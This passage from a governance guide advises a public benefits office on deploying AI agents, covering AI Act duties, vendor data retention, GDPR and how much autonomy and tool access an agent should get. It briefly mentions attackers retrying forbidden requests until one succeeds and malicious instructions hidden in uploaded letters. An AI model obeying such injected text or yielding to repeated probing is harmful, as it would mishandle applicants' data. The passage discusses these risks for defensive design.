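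Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties, such as publishing a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, an organisation that modifies someone else's model takes on these duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. Even then, it only has to document its own changes. If the organisation can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk (broadly, the most capable ones) and a third of 10^23 for others, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

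Very few organisations will reach the limit. Lu and colleagues put the training of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters at about 6.4 million GPU hours. The SEA-LION team adapted a Llama model of that size in about 76,000 GPU hours, or roughly 1% of that time. The guideline is not legally binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guideline.

Staying below the limit doesn't reduce the office's duties for the system as a whole. If the office lightly fine-tunes a model and uses it to assess claims, it is still the provider of a high-risk system, though not of the model. If it trained a general-purpose model from scratch, it could take on a model provider's duties even without releasing the model, because the Commission counts internal use that affects people's rights as placing a model on the market.

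### Do bought systems succeed more often?

*The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from Project NANDA at MIT, is the best-known evidence. It draws on interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders at four conferences and a review of more than 300 public AI projects, conducted between January and June 2025. Tools from external partnerships reached deployment about 67% of the time, and tools built internally about 33%. Internal builds therefore succeeded about half as often, although Fortune (2025) reported "only one-third as often".

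The figures are weaker than they look because the organisations reported their own results and did not all define success in the same way. Challapally and colleagues also lacked precise data on how many projects of each kind there were. They give the percentages as success rates, but in a table elsewhere they give almost the same numbers as shares of all deployments. These are different quantities. If five of 30 internal projects and five of 10 partnerships reached deployment, each group would account for half the deployments, but the partnerships' success rate would be three times as high.

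The percentages are also hard to reconcile with the report's best-known finding, that only 5% of organisations got custom or task-specific AI tools into production. That figure covers only tools that users or executives said had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, which is a stricter test than deployment.

Even if the percentages are right, they don't show that buying causes success. Challapally and colleagues acknowledge that the organisations that chose partnerships may have been better at procurement or had different technical abilities. Organisations might also buy tools for common jobs and build them only for harder, unusual ones. Project NANDA also has an interest in the subject, since the report promotes the project's own system for connecting agents.

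The main difficulty for a design review is that the "buy" group included tools that customers developed together with vendors, while the "build" group covered only tools that organisations built and maintained fully in-house. An office that writes its own software around a vendor's model doesn't fit neatly into either group. The research also ended in mid-2025, before coding agents had made building as cheap as it is now.

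techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026) reports on a half-day workshop that the UK technology trade association held in March 2026 with vendors, buyers, lawyers and risk managers. It found that vendors disclosed too little and that buyers lacked the knowledge or bargaining power to get more. Few buyers asked for model cards, which describe a model's uses and limits, largely because buyers couldn't interpret them. Vendors also switched on AI features in products that customers already had, sometimes without telling them. A workshop can't show how common these problems are, but an office can check its own contracts for them.

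*Create Your Own Work Stack* (2026) describes a start-up that was spending $325 a month on commercial AI and moved some of that work to a model on its own server. The local model replaced an estimated $88 to $117 of the monthly spending and cost $10 to $30 a month to run, for a saving of $58 to $107. However, the team also had to build its own monitoring, which took engineers away from commercial work, and one day of an engineer's time would probably cost more than the monthly saving. The start-up did become less dependent on outside providers for its internal information, and it kept using commercial models where they were clearly better.

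None of this gives the benefits office a success rate it can use. It would learn more by running two candidate systems on a few hundred old claims whose correct outcomes it already knows.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Open-weight models are getting closer to the performance of the best closed ones, according to Lu and colleagues. Whether a cheaper but weaker model is good value depends on the consequences of its mistakes. Suppose a closed model assesses 90 files in 100 correctly, and an open-weight model assesses 80 correctly at a tenth of the price. The open-weight model costs about a ninth as much per correct assessment, but it makes twice as many mistakes, and a caseworker may not notice that it has misread a doctor's letter. General test scores are weak evidence of how well a model reads doctors' letters, so the office would have to measure the gap on its own files.

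Anyone can download an open-weight model, but running a large one takes expensive hardware. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) estimated that Kimi K2, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, needed sixteen Nvidia A100 processors, which cost $240,000. A model with 235 billion parameters needed four, which cost $60,000.

The four-processor machine could handle about 253 million tokens a month if it ran eight hours a day on 22 days. For the benefits office, that is about 12,000 tokens per application, enough for a letter and a few bank statements but possibly not for a thick medical file that the agent reads several times. Running the machine around the clock would at least triple its capacity. A public office could afford the machine, but the staff who maintain it are likely to cost more because they have to be paid every year.

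### The vendor's model or one's own?

A large vendor has security staff who watch for attacks day and night. The benefits office might have two engineers, and sometimes only one at work. If it runs its own model, somebody has to patch the software, control access to the machines and respond when they fail at the weekend. The vendor also improves its models faster than the office could, and spreads the cost of testing them over thousands of customers. For most organisations, these are probably good enough reasons to use a vendor's model, provided they can send their data outside the organisation. But the vendor secures only its own part of the system. Its security team won't make it safe for the office to give its agent an account that can change anyone's bank details.

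The best argument for an organisation running its own model is that it controls when the model changes. Suppose an applicant appeals 18 months after a refusal, and the tribunal asks why the agent recommended it. An office that kept the model's weights, the prompt and the documents can run the case again on the same version. If it rented the model, the vendor may have retired that version. Repeating the recommendation doesn't fully explain it, since nobody can read a model's reasons from its parameters, but the office can change one document at a time and see which changes alter the recommendation.

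Lu and colleagues found that the major vendors often replace or retire model versions within months to about a year. Large companies in Challapally and colleagues' interviews took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full use, so a model could be near retirement by the time the system launches. A benefits agent that stays in service for five years might go through five or more forced changes. Vendors can also cut off access for reasons unrelated to the product, and customers can lose it because of politics, as the Pentagon did with Claude.

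An office that runs its own model can choose when to replace it, so it can avoid switching during its busiest month. It can also put the change off for too long and end up with a model much worse than what everyone else is using.

### Contract terms that narrow the difference

A buyer can get some of this control by contract. The UK Government's AI playbook (2025) advises departments to expect the same standards of responsible use from systems they buy as from those they build themselves, and to involve commercial staff from the start. For the benefits office, five arrangements matter most.

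| Arrangement | What the office should seek | What it doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of model changes | A fixed version, and enough notice to retest before the vendor changes or retires it | The vendor still sets the deadline |
| Audit rights | Test results, known failures, and access for an independent auditor after a serious incident | The office needs someone who can interpret them |
| Log access | Every input, output and tool call, in a format that other software can read | Logs show what the agent did but not always why |
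| Exit help | Export of data and settings, and a period in which the old and new systems run side by side | Staff still have to learn the new system |
| A tested substitute | The right to test and use a second vendor's system | The office has to keep those tests up to date |

If retesting takes the office six weeks, 30 days' notice is too short, so the office should time a full round of tests before it negotiates. The log clause also matters legally, because a deployer's duty to keep logs covers only those under its control. The contract should also forbid the vendor from switching on new AI features without the office's consent.

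A small office may not get all of this. Large vendors often offer standard terms, and techUK's workshop found that buyers have little leverage. Several offices could negotiate together, or the office could choose a smaller vendor that wants the business. If a vendor will not give any notice of model changes, the office should not let that vendor's model recommend refusals.

### What it costs the benefits office

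Suppose that running its own model would cost the office €300,000 a year for staff and hardware, plus €0.10 per case. A vendor's model costs €0.50 per case with no fixed fee. All these figures are assumptions. For n cases a year, the two options cost the same when

300,000 + 0.10n = 0.50n

which gives n = 750,000. The office has only 250,000 cases. It would pay €125,000 a year for the vendor's model and €325,000 to run its own, or €1.30 per case.

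| Change in the assumptions | Cases a year needed to break even |
|---|---|
| None | 750,000 |
| Running its own model costs €200,000 a year plus €0.10 per case | 500,000 |
| The vendor halves its price to €0.25 | 2,000,000 |
| The agent reads every file twice, which doubles both costs per case | 375,000 |
| The vendor's model changes cost the office €60,000 a year in retesting | 600,000 |

The office falls short in every row. Three offices of the same size could reach 750,000 cases by sharing one installation, if sharing didn't raise the fixed cost.

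The calculation leaves out mistakes, which could easily matter more than the price. If one model makes one more mistake per 100 cases than the other, that is 2,500 extra mistakes a year. If each takes half an hour to correct, by a caseworker whose time costs €40 an hour, correcting them would cost €50,000 and take up all ten caseworkers' review time for about 21 days. A model that was four percentage points more accurate would offset the €200,000 difference. This estimate assumes that somebody notices the mistakes, and it leaves out the harm to an applicant who goes a month without income.

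The cost of complying with the AI Act makes little difference here, because the office would be the provider in both cases. It matters more when the alternative is a finished product, because the vendor does much of the compliance work and includes the cost in the price. The calculation also does not include hosted open-weight models. If one cost €0.20 per case, or €50,000 a year, the office could spend up to €75,000 a year on extra engineering before the vendor's model became cheaper.

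On these figures, the office has no financial reason to run its own model. It should compare a finished product with a rented model, closed or open-weight, by testing both on claims it handles. If it rents, it should keep the prompts, test cases and logs on its own systems so that it can change providers. Lu and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what would make an organisation reconsider its choice. This office could sensibly reconsider if the vendor's price rose above €1.30 per case, if a model was to be retired with too little notice for retesting, or if a rule required medical records to stay in the building.

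## What happens to sensitive data sent to a model that someone else runs?

Suppose the benefits office rents a vendor's model, and an applicant for disability benefit uploads a doctor's letter. The agent's software encrypts the letter before sending it over the internet, but the vendor has to decrypt it before the model can process it. The vendor can then keep copies in several places, with different readers and deletion dates for each.

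### The path of one letter

The agent's software builds a prompt from its instructions, the letter and whatever it retrieves from the case database, perhaps an earlier claim or a partner's income. When someone uploads a single page, a careless database query could send the vendor their whole household's file. The office will only find this out if it logs the finished prompt as well as the upload.

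The table follows the letter mainly under the terms that OpenAI offers businesses that connect their own software to its models.

| Where the letter goes | Who can read it | How long it stays | How the office would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, including retrieved records | Vendor's systems | While the model answers, plus up to 24 hours in an encrypted cache | Its own copy of the full prompt |
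| Saved responses and uploaded files | Vendor's systems, and anyone holding the office's access key | At least 30 days for a saved response; until deletion for a file | A list of stored items |
| Abuse-monitoring logs | Automated checks, and sometimes authorised staff | Up to 30 days, or longer for legal or safety reasons | Access logs, if the vendor offers them |
| Subcontractors | Depends on each one's job | Depends on their contracts | The vendor's list of subcontractors |
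| Connected tools | The company that runs the tool | That company's own terms | Its own record of tool calls |
| Agent's memory | Anyone whose later case brings up the note | Until somebody deletes it | A search for a test applicant's name |
| Training data, if the terms allow it | Possibly other users, if the model repeats a passage | As long as anyone uses the model | No reliable test |
| Copies awaiting deletion | Whoever could read the original | Often up to 30 days | The vendor's word |

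The letter can pass through a subcontractor's systems on its way to the model. For example, OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests sent to its European address. If the agent also sends a Polish letter to a connected tool run by another company, such as a translation service, that company's retention terms apply to the copy it receives.

Developers can lengthen retention without meaning to. OpenAI's main interface for building agents saves responses by default, and its searchable document collections last until the customer deletes them. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes similar cases. One of Google's interfaces saves conversations unless the developer turns this off. When a model uses Google Search, Google keeps the queries in its logs for up to three days, and the customer can't prevent this. Reviewers should therefore approve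 a list of functions as well as a vendor.

Renting a model through a cloud company can make it unclear who holds the data. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which took effect in June 2026, data retained from its most capable models stays in Google's cloud when customers rent them there. Google tells customers they must let it share this data with Anthropic to use two of these models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both statements can be true if Anthropic's checks run inside Google's cloud, but the office would have to ask whether they do.

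A vendor that keeps logs for 30 days holds about 20,000 applicants' records at any time, and it may keep some for much longer. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company keeps content that its automated checks flag as a violation of its usage policy for up to two years, and the safety scores for up to seven. Doctors' letters describe overdoses and assaults, so a few could set off the checks by mistake. If one application in 1,000 did, Anthropic could hold about 500 flagged applications after the system had run for two years.

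The office's engineers can test part of this path before launch. They would send the system an invented letter that contains a unique name, then search the saved responses, the agent's memory and the office's own logs for that name. The test can't cover the vendor's internal logs.

### Use that nobody monitors

"Unmonitored" here can mean that staff use a tool the organisation never approved, such as a personal chatbot account, or that the organisation approved a tool but keeps no record of what goes through it. In either case, nobody can later establish whose records were sent outside the organisation.

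The first kind is very common. In *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 47 countries, 48% of employees who used AI at work said they had uploaded company information to public AI tools. Microsoft found in October 2025 that 71% of UK employees had used unapproved consumer AI tools at work. Challapally and colleagues found that staff at over 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies had bought an official subscription.

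These figures come from surveys, and "company information" could include material that isn't sensitive. The security firm Netskope measured network traffic instead. Its *Cloud and Threat Report* for 2026 found that 47% of people using generative AI at work did so through personal accounts, down from 78% a year earlier, as more employers provided accounts. Netskope sells monitoring, so its customers probably watch their networks more closely than most organizations do. An office with no figures of its own might reasonably assume that about half of its AI users use personal accounts at work.

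Evidence on the second kind is weaker. Gravitee, which sells software for managing agents, surveyed more than 900 executives and technical staff for its 2026 report on agent security. Respondents said that, on average, 47% of their organisation's agents were actively monitored or secured. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025) found that only 34% of organisations with AI governance policies regularly checked for unapproved AI. Neither figure measures the share of approved traffic that is logged, which a reviewer would want to know.

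Caseworkers with 3.6 minutes per file will probably look for a quicker way to read a medical report. If the office bans outside models without approving an alternative, caseworkers will probably use them on their phones, where the office can't see what they send. A summarising tool on the office's own systems would remove most of the reason to use outside models.

### What the main providers promise

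What happens to the data a caseworker enters depends as much on the type of account as on the company that provides it. OpenAI may train its models on chats from personal accounts, depending on the user's settings, but by default it doesn't train on content from business accounts. Its authorised staff and service providers can read personal chats to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve the models. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) warns users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

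OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* give the retention terms for personal accounts. For business customers, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own data centres and states that OpenAI can't see customers' prompts.

| Product | Training on content | Usual retention | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business interface | Only if the customer opts in | Logs for up to 30 days | Some functions store data until deletion |
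| OpenAI, personal ChatGPT | Depends on the user's settings | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Separately saved files survive the chat |
| Anthropic, business interface | Only with explicit permission | Up to 30 days | Flagged content for up to two years |
| Anthropic, personal Claude | If the user allows it | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to five years, without identifying details, if the user allows training |
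| Google, Gemini models in its cloud | Only with permission | Up to 24 hours in a cache | Suspicious prompts for up to 90 days under the standard online terms |
| Google, personal Gemini | Yes, while activity saving is on | 18 months unless the user changes it | Chats that people have reviewed, for up to three years |
| Microsoft, OpenAI's models in its cloud | Only with permission | Saved items until the customer deletes them | Microsoft staff may review flagged prompts |

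A caseworker who pastes the letter into a personal Gemini account and deletes the chat an hour later may not have removed it. If a reviewer has already seen the chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account. Disconnecting it protects the identity of the caseworker more than that of the applicant, whose name may be in the letter. Anthropic will stop using a chat for future training once the user turns off the setting that allows this, but it doesn't remove the chat from models it has already trained.

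Two customers of the same product can also have different terms. Google may log suspicious prompts and let its employees read them if the customer accepted the standard online terms, but it exempts customers with a negotiated master agreement by default. The office should therefore check its signed contract against the product's public description.

### When a promise can't be kept or checked

In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted to search the logs for evidence. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, the court reasoned that even short-lived data can become critical once litigation begins, and that it was too early to decide whether the demand was proportionate.

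OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order covered personal ChatGPT accounts, the Team plan and ordinary business use of OpenAI's interface. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise, the education plan or customers with a zero-retention agreement, whose data OpenAI had never stored. If an office had relied on the normal 30-day deletion, OpenAI would have kept its applicants' records for longer because of a dispute about newspaper articles.

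The parties later agreed to end OpenAI's duty to preserve ChatGPT data. Judge Ona Wang approved the agreement on 9 October 2025, according to Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data*, and the duty ended as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep some of the data it had already set aside, though not conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. The court separately ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that order in January 2026.

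A model provider's suppliers can have breaches even if they never handle a prompt. OpenAI used a firm called Mixpanel to analyse visits to the website where developers manage their accounts. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) reports that an attacker copied data that included names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no prompts, responses or passwords. This breach would not have exposed the benefits office's letters, but a criminal could have used the details of the office's engineers to send them convincing messages that appeared to come from OpenAI.

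Mixpanel discovered the intrusion on 9 November 2025 and gave OpenAI the affected dataset 16 days later, on 25 November. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation normally has 72 hours after becoming aware of a personal data breach to report it to the regulator. A slow supplier therefore delays both that report and any warning to applicants. The office's contract should give the vendor a deadline in hours and require it to set similar deadlines for its own suppliers.

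Two disputes in 2026 concerned how labs use what people type into their models. In September, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the gene-editing system. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, CNN reported in October in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying and thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team can't access them, according to The New York Times' September article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

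The other dispute was about OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the two months before the result. OpenAI denies having seen the work and says those prompts could not have influenced its model, as Live Science reported in September in *Why would you ruin your career?*

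Neither case shows that a lab used anyone's prompts. Separate groups often reach the same result at about the same time, and Buckmaster's complaint is mainly about what OpenAI heard. But outsiders can't confirm the denials, because only the labs can see who opened their logs and what went into training.

Customers can also make some limited checks themselves. Anthropic records each time a reviewer opens retained data and offers eligible customers access logs. Microsoft lets customers approved for reduced monitoring confirm that the "ContentLogging" setting is off. Both checks rely on the vendor's own records, so an independent audit is worth asking for.

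### Zero retention and the detection of abuse

Under a zero-retention agreement, the vendor keeps neither the prompt nor the response after processing a request. A court can't order it to preserve text it no longer has, and an attacker can't steal that text from its logs. But OpenAI's file storage and document collections aren't eligible for zero retention, and OpenAI still keeps images that appear to show child sexual abuse because the law requires it to report them.

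A vendor that deletes everything also loses a way to catch abuse. It can still check each request as it arrives, but this can miss an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request until one works, or who spreads an attack over several accounts. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that stolen customer credentials are hard to detect without records of normal use. Microsoft warns that its abuse detection may be less accurate when its staff can't review content.

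For this reason, Anthropic introduced a 30-day minimum retention period for its most capable models in June 2026, even for customers that previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists these models and leaves its other Claude models under their existing terms. In August, OpenAI responded with a system that it said would make such retention unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted the two companies' approaches. Anthropic then announced its own alternative.

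In both systems, the customer keeps the logs in storage it controls, and the vendor's automated checks look for patterns across them. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company learns only the type and severity of a problem, while the customer sees the full alert. Anthropic sends alerts directly to the customer and doesn't require its own employees to review them. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but customers who choose their own storage pay their cloud company for that storage. Someone also has to investigate the alerts.

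Until its system is ready, Anthropic is letting eligible customers use the Fable models with zero retention for internal business applications. An agent that writes to people applying for benefits might not count as internal, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement. OpenAI can also end zero retention for particular customers on specific models, after written notice. Having a second model tested and ready would also help if either company did this.

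The office loses less from zero retention than it might expect, because vendors mainly look for serious misuse such as cyberattacks or work on biological weapons. They are unlikely to notice a caseworker looking up a neighbour's illness, since the request would look like ordinary work. The office has to monitor for such lookups itself, whichever terms it chooses. It can limit the damage from a stolen access key by restricting the key to requests from its own servers and capping daily spending.

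### Legal duties before the first letter

Under the GDPR, the office is the controller because it decides why and how to use applicants' data. The vendor is normally a processor, which acts on the office's instructions. Three GDPR articles directly affect the design.

Article 25 requires the controller to build in data protection when it decides how to process the data. By default, the system may use only the data needed for each purpose. An agent that asks for a missing bank statement needs to know which documents have arrived, but it doesn't need to read the doctor's letter.

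Article 28 allows the office to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, under a binding contract. The vendor needs the office's authorisation to bring in a subcontractor. It must follow the office's documented instructions, support audits, and delete or return the data when the service ends. If it uses the letters for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis. The lawyers should therefore ask whether the vendor monitors for abuse as a processor or as a controller.

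Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before processing starts if the processing is likely to put people at high risk. Large-scale use of health data is one of the cases it lists, so an office that handles 250,000 applications a year will almost certainly need an assessment. The assessment must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. If the risk is still high after those measures, the office must consult the data protection authority before processing starts. The office also needs a specific legal ground under Article 9 to process health data.

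These duties apply to trials too. If the office compares two models on a few hundred old claims, it is processing real people's medical records, so it needs the contract and the assessment before the trial. Invented letters are enough for earlier experiments.

The Australian Government's addendum on agents requires agencies to confirm that the data's quality, governance and security are fit for the system's level of autonomy before they go beyond early design or experiments. GDPR, by contrast, would let a team build the whole system and finish its impact assessment the week before launch, when any problems it found would be expensive to fix. The Australian rule is better for a design review, and an EU office can adopt it voluntarily.

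### What each option costs

| Option | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Not sending the data | Every later exposure of that data | The model can't use it |
| Removing identifiers | Casual recognition of applicants | Missed details, and errors where identity matters |
| Logging gateway | Unrecorded use of approved tools | Engineering, and a new store of sensitive data |
| Regional hosting | Storage or processing in unexpected countries | 10% more for OpenAI's newer models |
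| Zero retention | Theft or forced preservation of old logs | Some functions, and some abuse detection |
| Confidential computing | Most access by the host's staff while the model runs | Fewer models to choose from, and a small slowdown |
| Running its own model | Any need to send data to a model vendor | About €200,000 a year more in the earlier example |

Removing identifiers means replacing names and numbers with placeholders and keeping the key inside the office. Software misses some identifiers. If it catches 99% of them and a file contains 20, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, assuming the misses are independent. At 1,000 files a day, that would be roughly 180 files.

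Perfect removal wouldn't make the letters anonymous either. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye estimated in 2019 that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. A letter that mentions a rare disease, a village and a former employer may need far fewer. Language models have also made matching easier. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen and colleagues matched anonymous online accounts to their owners or to the owners' other accounts. They found up to 68% of the matches at 90% precision, while the best method without a language model found almost none. Those tests used public posts, so the rate for medical letters could be quite different. Placeholders are still worth using because they make casual snooping harder, but the office should treat letters that contain them as personal data.

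A logging gateway is a server that every request to a model must pass through. It can record the full prompt, remove fields that a task doesn't need and block unapproved tools. Storing the prompts is cheap, since at 12,000 tokens per application, or about 48,000 characters, a year of them takes up roughly 12 gigabytes. Protecting the log costs more, because it soon becomes one of the most sensitive collections of data in the office and needs its own access limits and deletion date.

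Small differences in wording determine what regional hosting covers. OpenAI stores and processes data in its European region, but its UK region covers only storage. Microsoft's "Global" deployments may process prompts anywhere the model runs, while its EU "DataZone" deployments keep processing within the EU. Hosting data in a particular region doesn't remove foreign legal claims to it. In June 2025, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that the company couldn't guarantee it would never pass French citizens' data to US authorities without French approval.

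Confidential computing keeps data encrypted in memory while the processor works on it, and lets customers check cryptographically which software is running before they send anything. In a 2024 benchmark by the company Phala, Nvidia's version slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7%. In October 2025, however, an attack called TEE.fail extracted secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors with equipment costing under $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so confidential computing still protects data well from a curious administrator, but less well from a host determined to read it.

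### The choice for the benefits office

The office should rent a model hosted in the EU with zero retention, send all requests through its own gateway, and keep most of each file away from the vendor. Ordinary code can handle names, bank details and account numbers before the office sends the prompt. The office should send the model a doctor's letter only when the claim depends on a medical condition, and it should turn off the vendor's file storage, memory and web search.

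The office probably doesn't need one of the most capable models to read letters, so it can choose one without compulsory data retention. If a trial on old claims showed that only the most capable models read the letters accurately enough, the office could use one of those and keep the logs in its own storage.

A 10% regional surcharge would cost the office €12,500 a year, reducing what it saves by renting from €200,000 to €187,500. The office could spend anything less than €187,500 a year on the gateway and still pay less than it would for its own model, and it would want most of the same logging around its own model anyway. Running its own model would better protect the letters from the vendor, but an office with two engineers may be worse than the vendor at keeping everyone else out.

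A serious objection to sending the letters to any agent is that deciding disability claims is both risky and sensitive. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

The office can address much of this concern by splitting up the work. One model reads the letter and fills in a fixed form, with no tools and no memory. The agent that writes to applicants sees only a list of missing documents. A malicious instruction in the letter could still make the first model fill in the form wrongly, but that model couldn't send the letter anywhere. If the vendor refuses zero retention or won't name its subcontractors, the office should use an open-weight model on an EU host that accepts those terms. Caseworkers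 should handle medical letters until that model is in place.

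## How much should the system be able to do, and how much of it unsupervised?

The benefits office now plans to have one model read doctors' letters and a separate agent write to applicants. Reviewers still have to decide what each may change and how often it must stop for a caseworker. They should decide this separately for each step, because an agent that can safely ask for a missing bank statement by itself may be unfit to refuse a claim.

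### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the role that the design leaves to the user.

| Level | User's role | How a claim might proceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The caseworker runs the case and asks the agent for help, such as a summary of a bank statement |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two share the work, and the caseworker can edit or take over any part |
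| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the caseworker's views along the way |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone but stops when it gets stuck or needs approval for a consequential action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent finishes the claim while the caseworker watches |

Feng and colleagues apply five levels of autonomy to one request, to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, while keeping the model, tools and computer the same. At level 1, the user plans the research and the agent suggests search terms. By level 4, the agent picks the datasets itself and interrupts the user only for things like a password, and at level 5 it delivers a report. Since only the design changes, they argue that autonomy is a choice separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a small,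 well-defined task. Even if a vendor demonstrates an agent completing a claim unaided, the office still has to decide how much to supervise it.

A level 3 agent asks open questions, while a level 4 agent proposes an answer and asks for confirmation. A caseworker has to read the doctor's letter to answer a level 3 agent's question, "What does this say about the applicant's ability to work?", but can approve a level 4 agent's proposed answer without opening the letter.

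Definitions of level 5 differ. In Feng and colleagues' version, the user can read the activity logs but has no control except an emergency off-switch. In Safin and Balta's adaptation of the scale, a supervisor can step in and review the exceptions that the system flags. The office should ask a supplier which version it is selling. The rest of this section uses Safin and Balta's definition.

Feng and colleagues also sketch a way to find out how much help an agent needs. Testers set a required success rate and run the agent alone. If it falls short, they add a little more human involvement each round until it reaches that rate. The office could do this with old claims, but the result would only show the least involvement at which the agent performs well enough on average, with a clumsy letter counted as just as bad as a wrongful refusal.

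### Five levels of agency

Safin and Balta add a second scale for what a system can reach and change.

| Level | What the system can do | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work on the text it receives, without tools | Summarise a letter |
| 2 | Use local tools that have no outside access | Check a form for conflicting dates |
| 3 | Read from other systems | Look up an earlier claim |
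| 4 | Make changes that are cheap to undo | Save a draft recommendation |
| 5 | Make changes that are costly to undo | Issue a payment |

A new tool raises the level only if it lets the system achieve something new for the task, so adding a second way to search the same database doesn't raise it.

Safin and Balta consider a system workable if it can either do a lot or work largely unsupervised, but not both. For example, an agent might scan new legislation around the clock but be unable to alter an official record, or it might update records only when an official tells it to. They see the most value in systems that can do a lot unsupervised, but also the greatest obstacles, because models make mistakes and the law often requires human involvement.

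Safin and Balta therefore argue that the scales are linked. The more an agent does alone, the fewer chances anyone has to correct it, so its designers should limit it to actions it can handle reliably. More powerful actions call for more supervision. They base this claim on reasoning, not measurement. They also draw curves that connect equally workable designs, but they assume no formal relationship behind the curves and leave the work of turning them into thresholds to later research.

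A rough calculation shows why the coupling is plausible. Checking every case pays for itself when

e × d × c > k

where e is the share of cases the agent gets wrong, d is the share of those mistakes that the check catches, c is the cost of a mistake that gets through, and k is the cost of one check. Suppose a check takes 3.6 minutes of a caseworker's time at €40 an hour, or €2.40, and catches half of all mistakes. The costs in the table are assumptions too.

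| Mistake | Cost if it gets through | Error rate above which the check pays |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a document to the wrong team | €10 | 48% |
| Asking for a paper the applicant has already sent | €40 | 12% |
| Paying the wrong amount | €600 | 0.8% |
| Refusing a valid claim | €5,000 | 0.1% |

An agent that is wrong in 2% of cases could do the first two jobs unsupervised, but not the last two. If the check catches only one mistake in ten, the formula's threshold for payments rises from 0.8% to 4%, and the office would save money by dropping the check. But the wrong payments would still go out, so when a check is weak, it is usually better to take away the agent's permission to pay.

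Reviewers may have questions that two scales don't cover. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades agents on autonomy, efficacy (roughly, the power to affect their surroundings), goal complexity and generality. Generality is a useful addition. An agent that only chases missing documents is much easier to test than a general office assistant with the same tools, because testers can list most of the situations it will face.

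### Ways to raise or lower the levels

The most direct way to control agency is tool provisioning, or deciding which tools the agent gets. The same model might have read-only access to a database in one system and write access in another. IMDA suggests as a rule of thumb that nobody should be able to give an agent permissions they don't have themselves. Permissions also need review after launch. In a scenario in guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, an organisation assesses a purchasing agent's broad access only once, and other agents gradually come to trust whatever it produces.

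Tool fencing limits what an agent can do with a tool it needs. The office could build a letter-sending tool that accepts only approved templates, always uses the address on file and rejects any other request. IMDA's framework includes a case study of Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that fences its payroll agent closely. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues an authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks any action outside those limits, and the agent never sees salaries or bank details. The case study gives no figures on errors or blocked payments.

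Write staging can turn a level 5 action into a level 4 one. The agent writes a provisional record, which takes effect only when somebody confirms it. Some record systems already support this. For the others, the office would have to build a separate holding area, which adds delay. Staging achieves little if software confirms every draft automatically at midnight and nobody looks at the drafts first.

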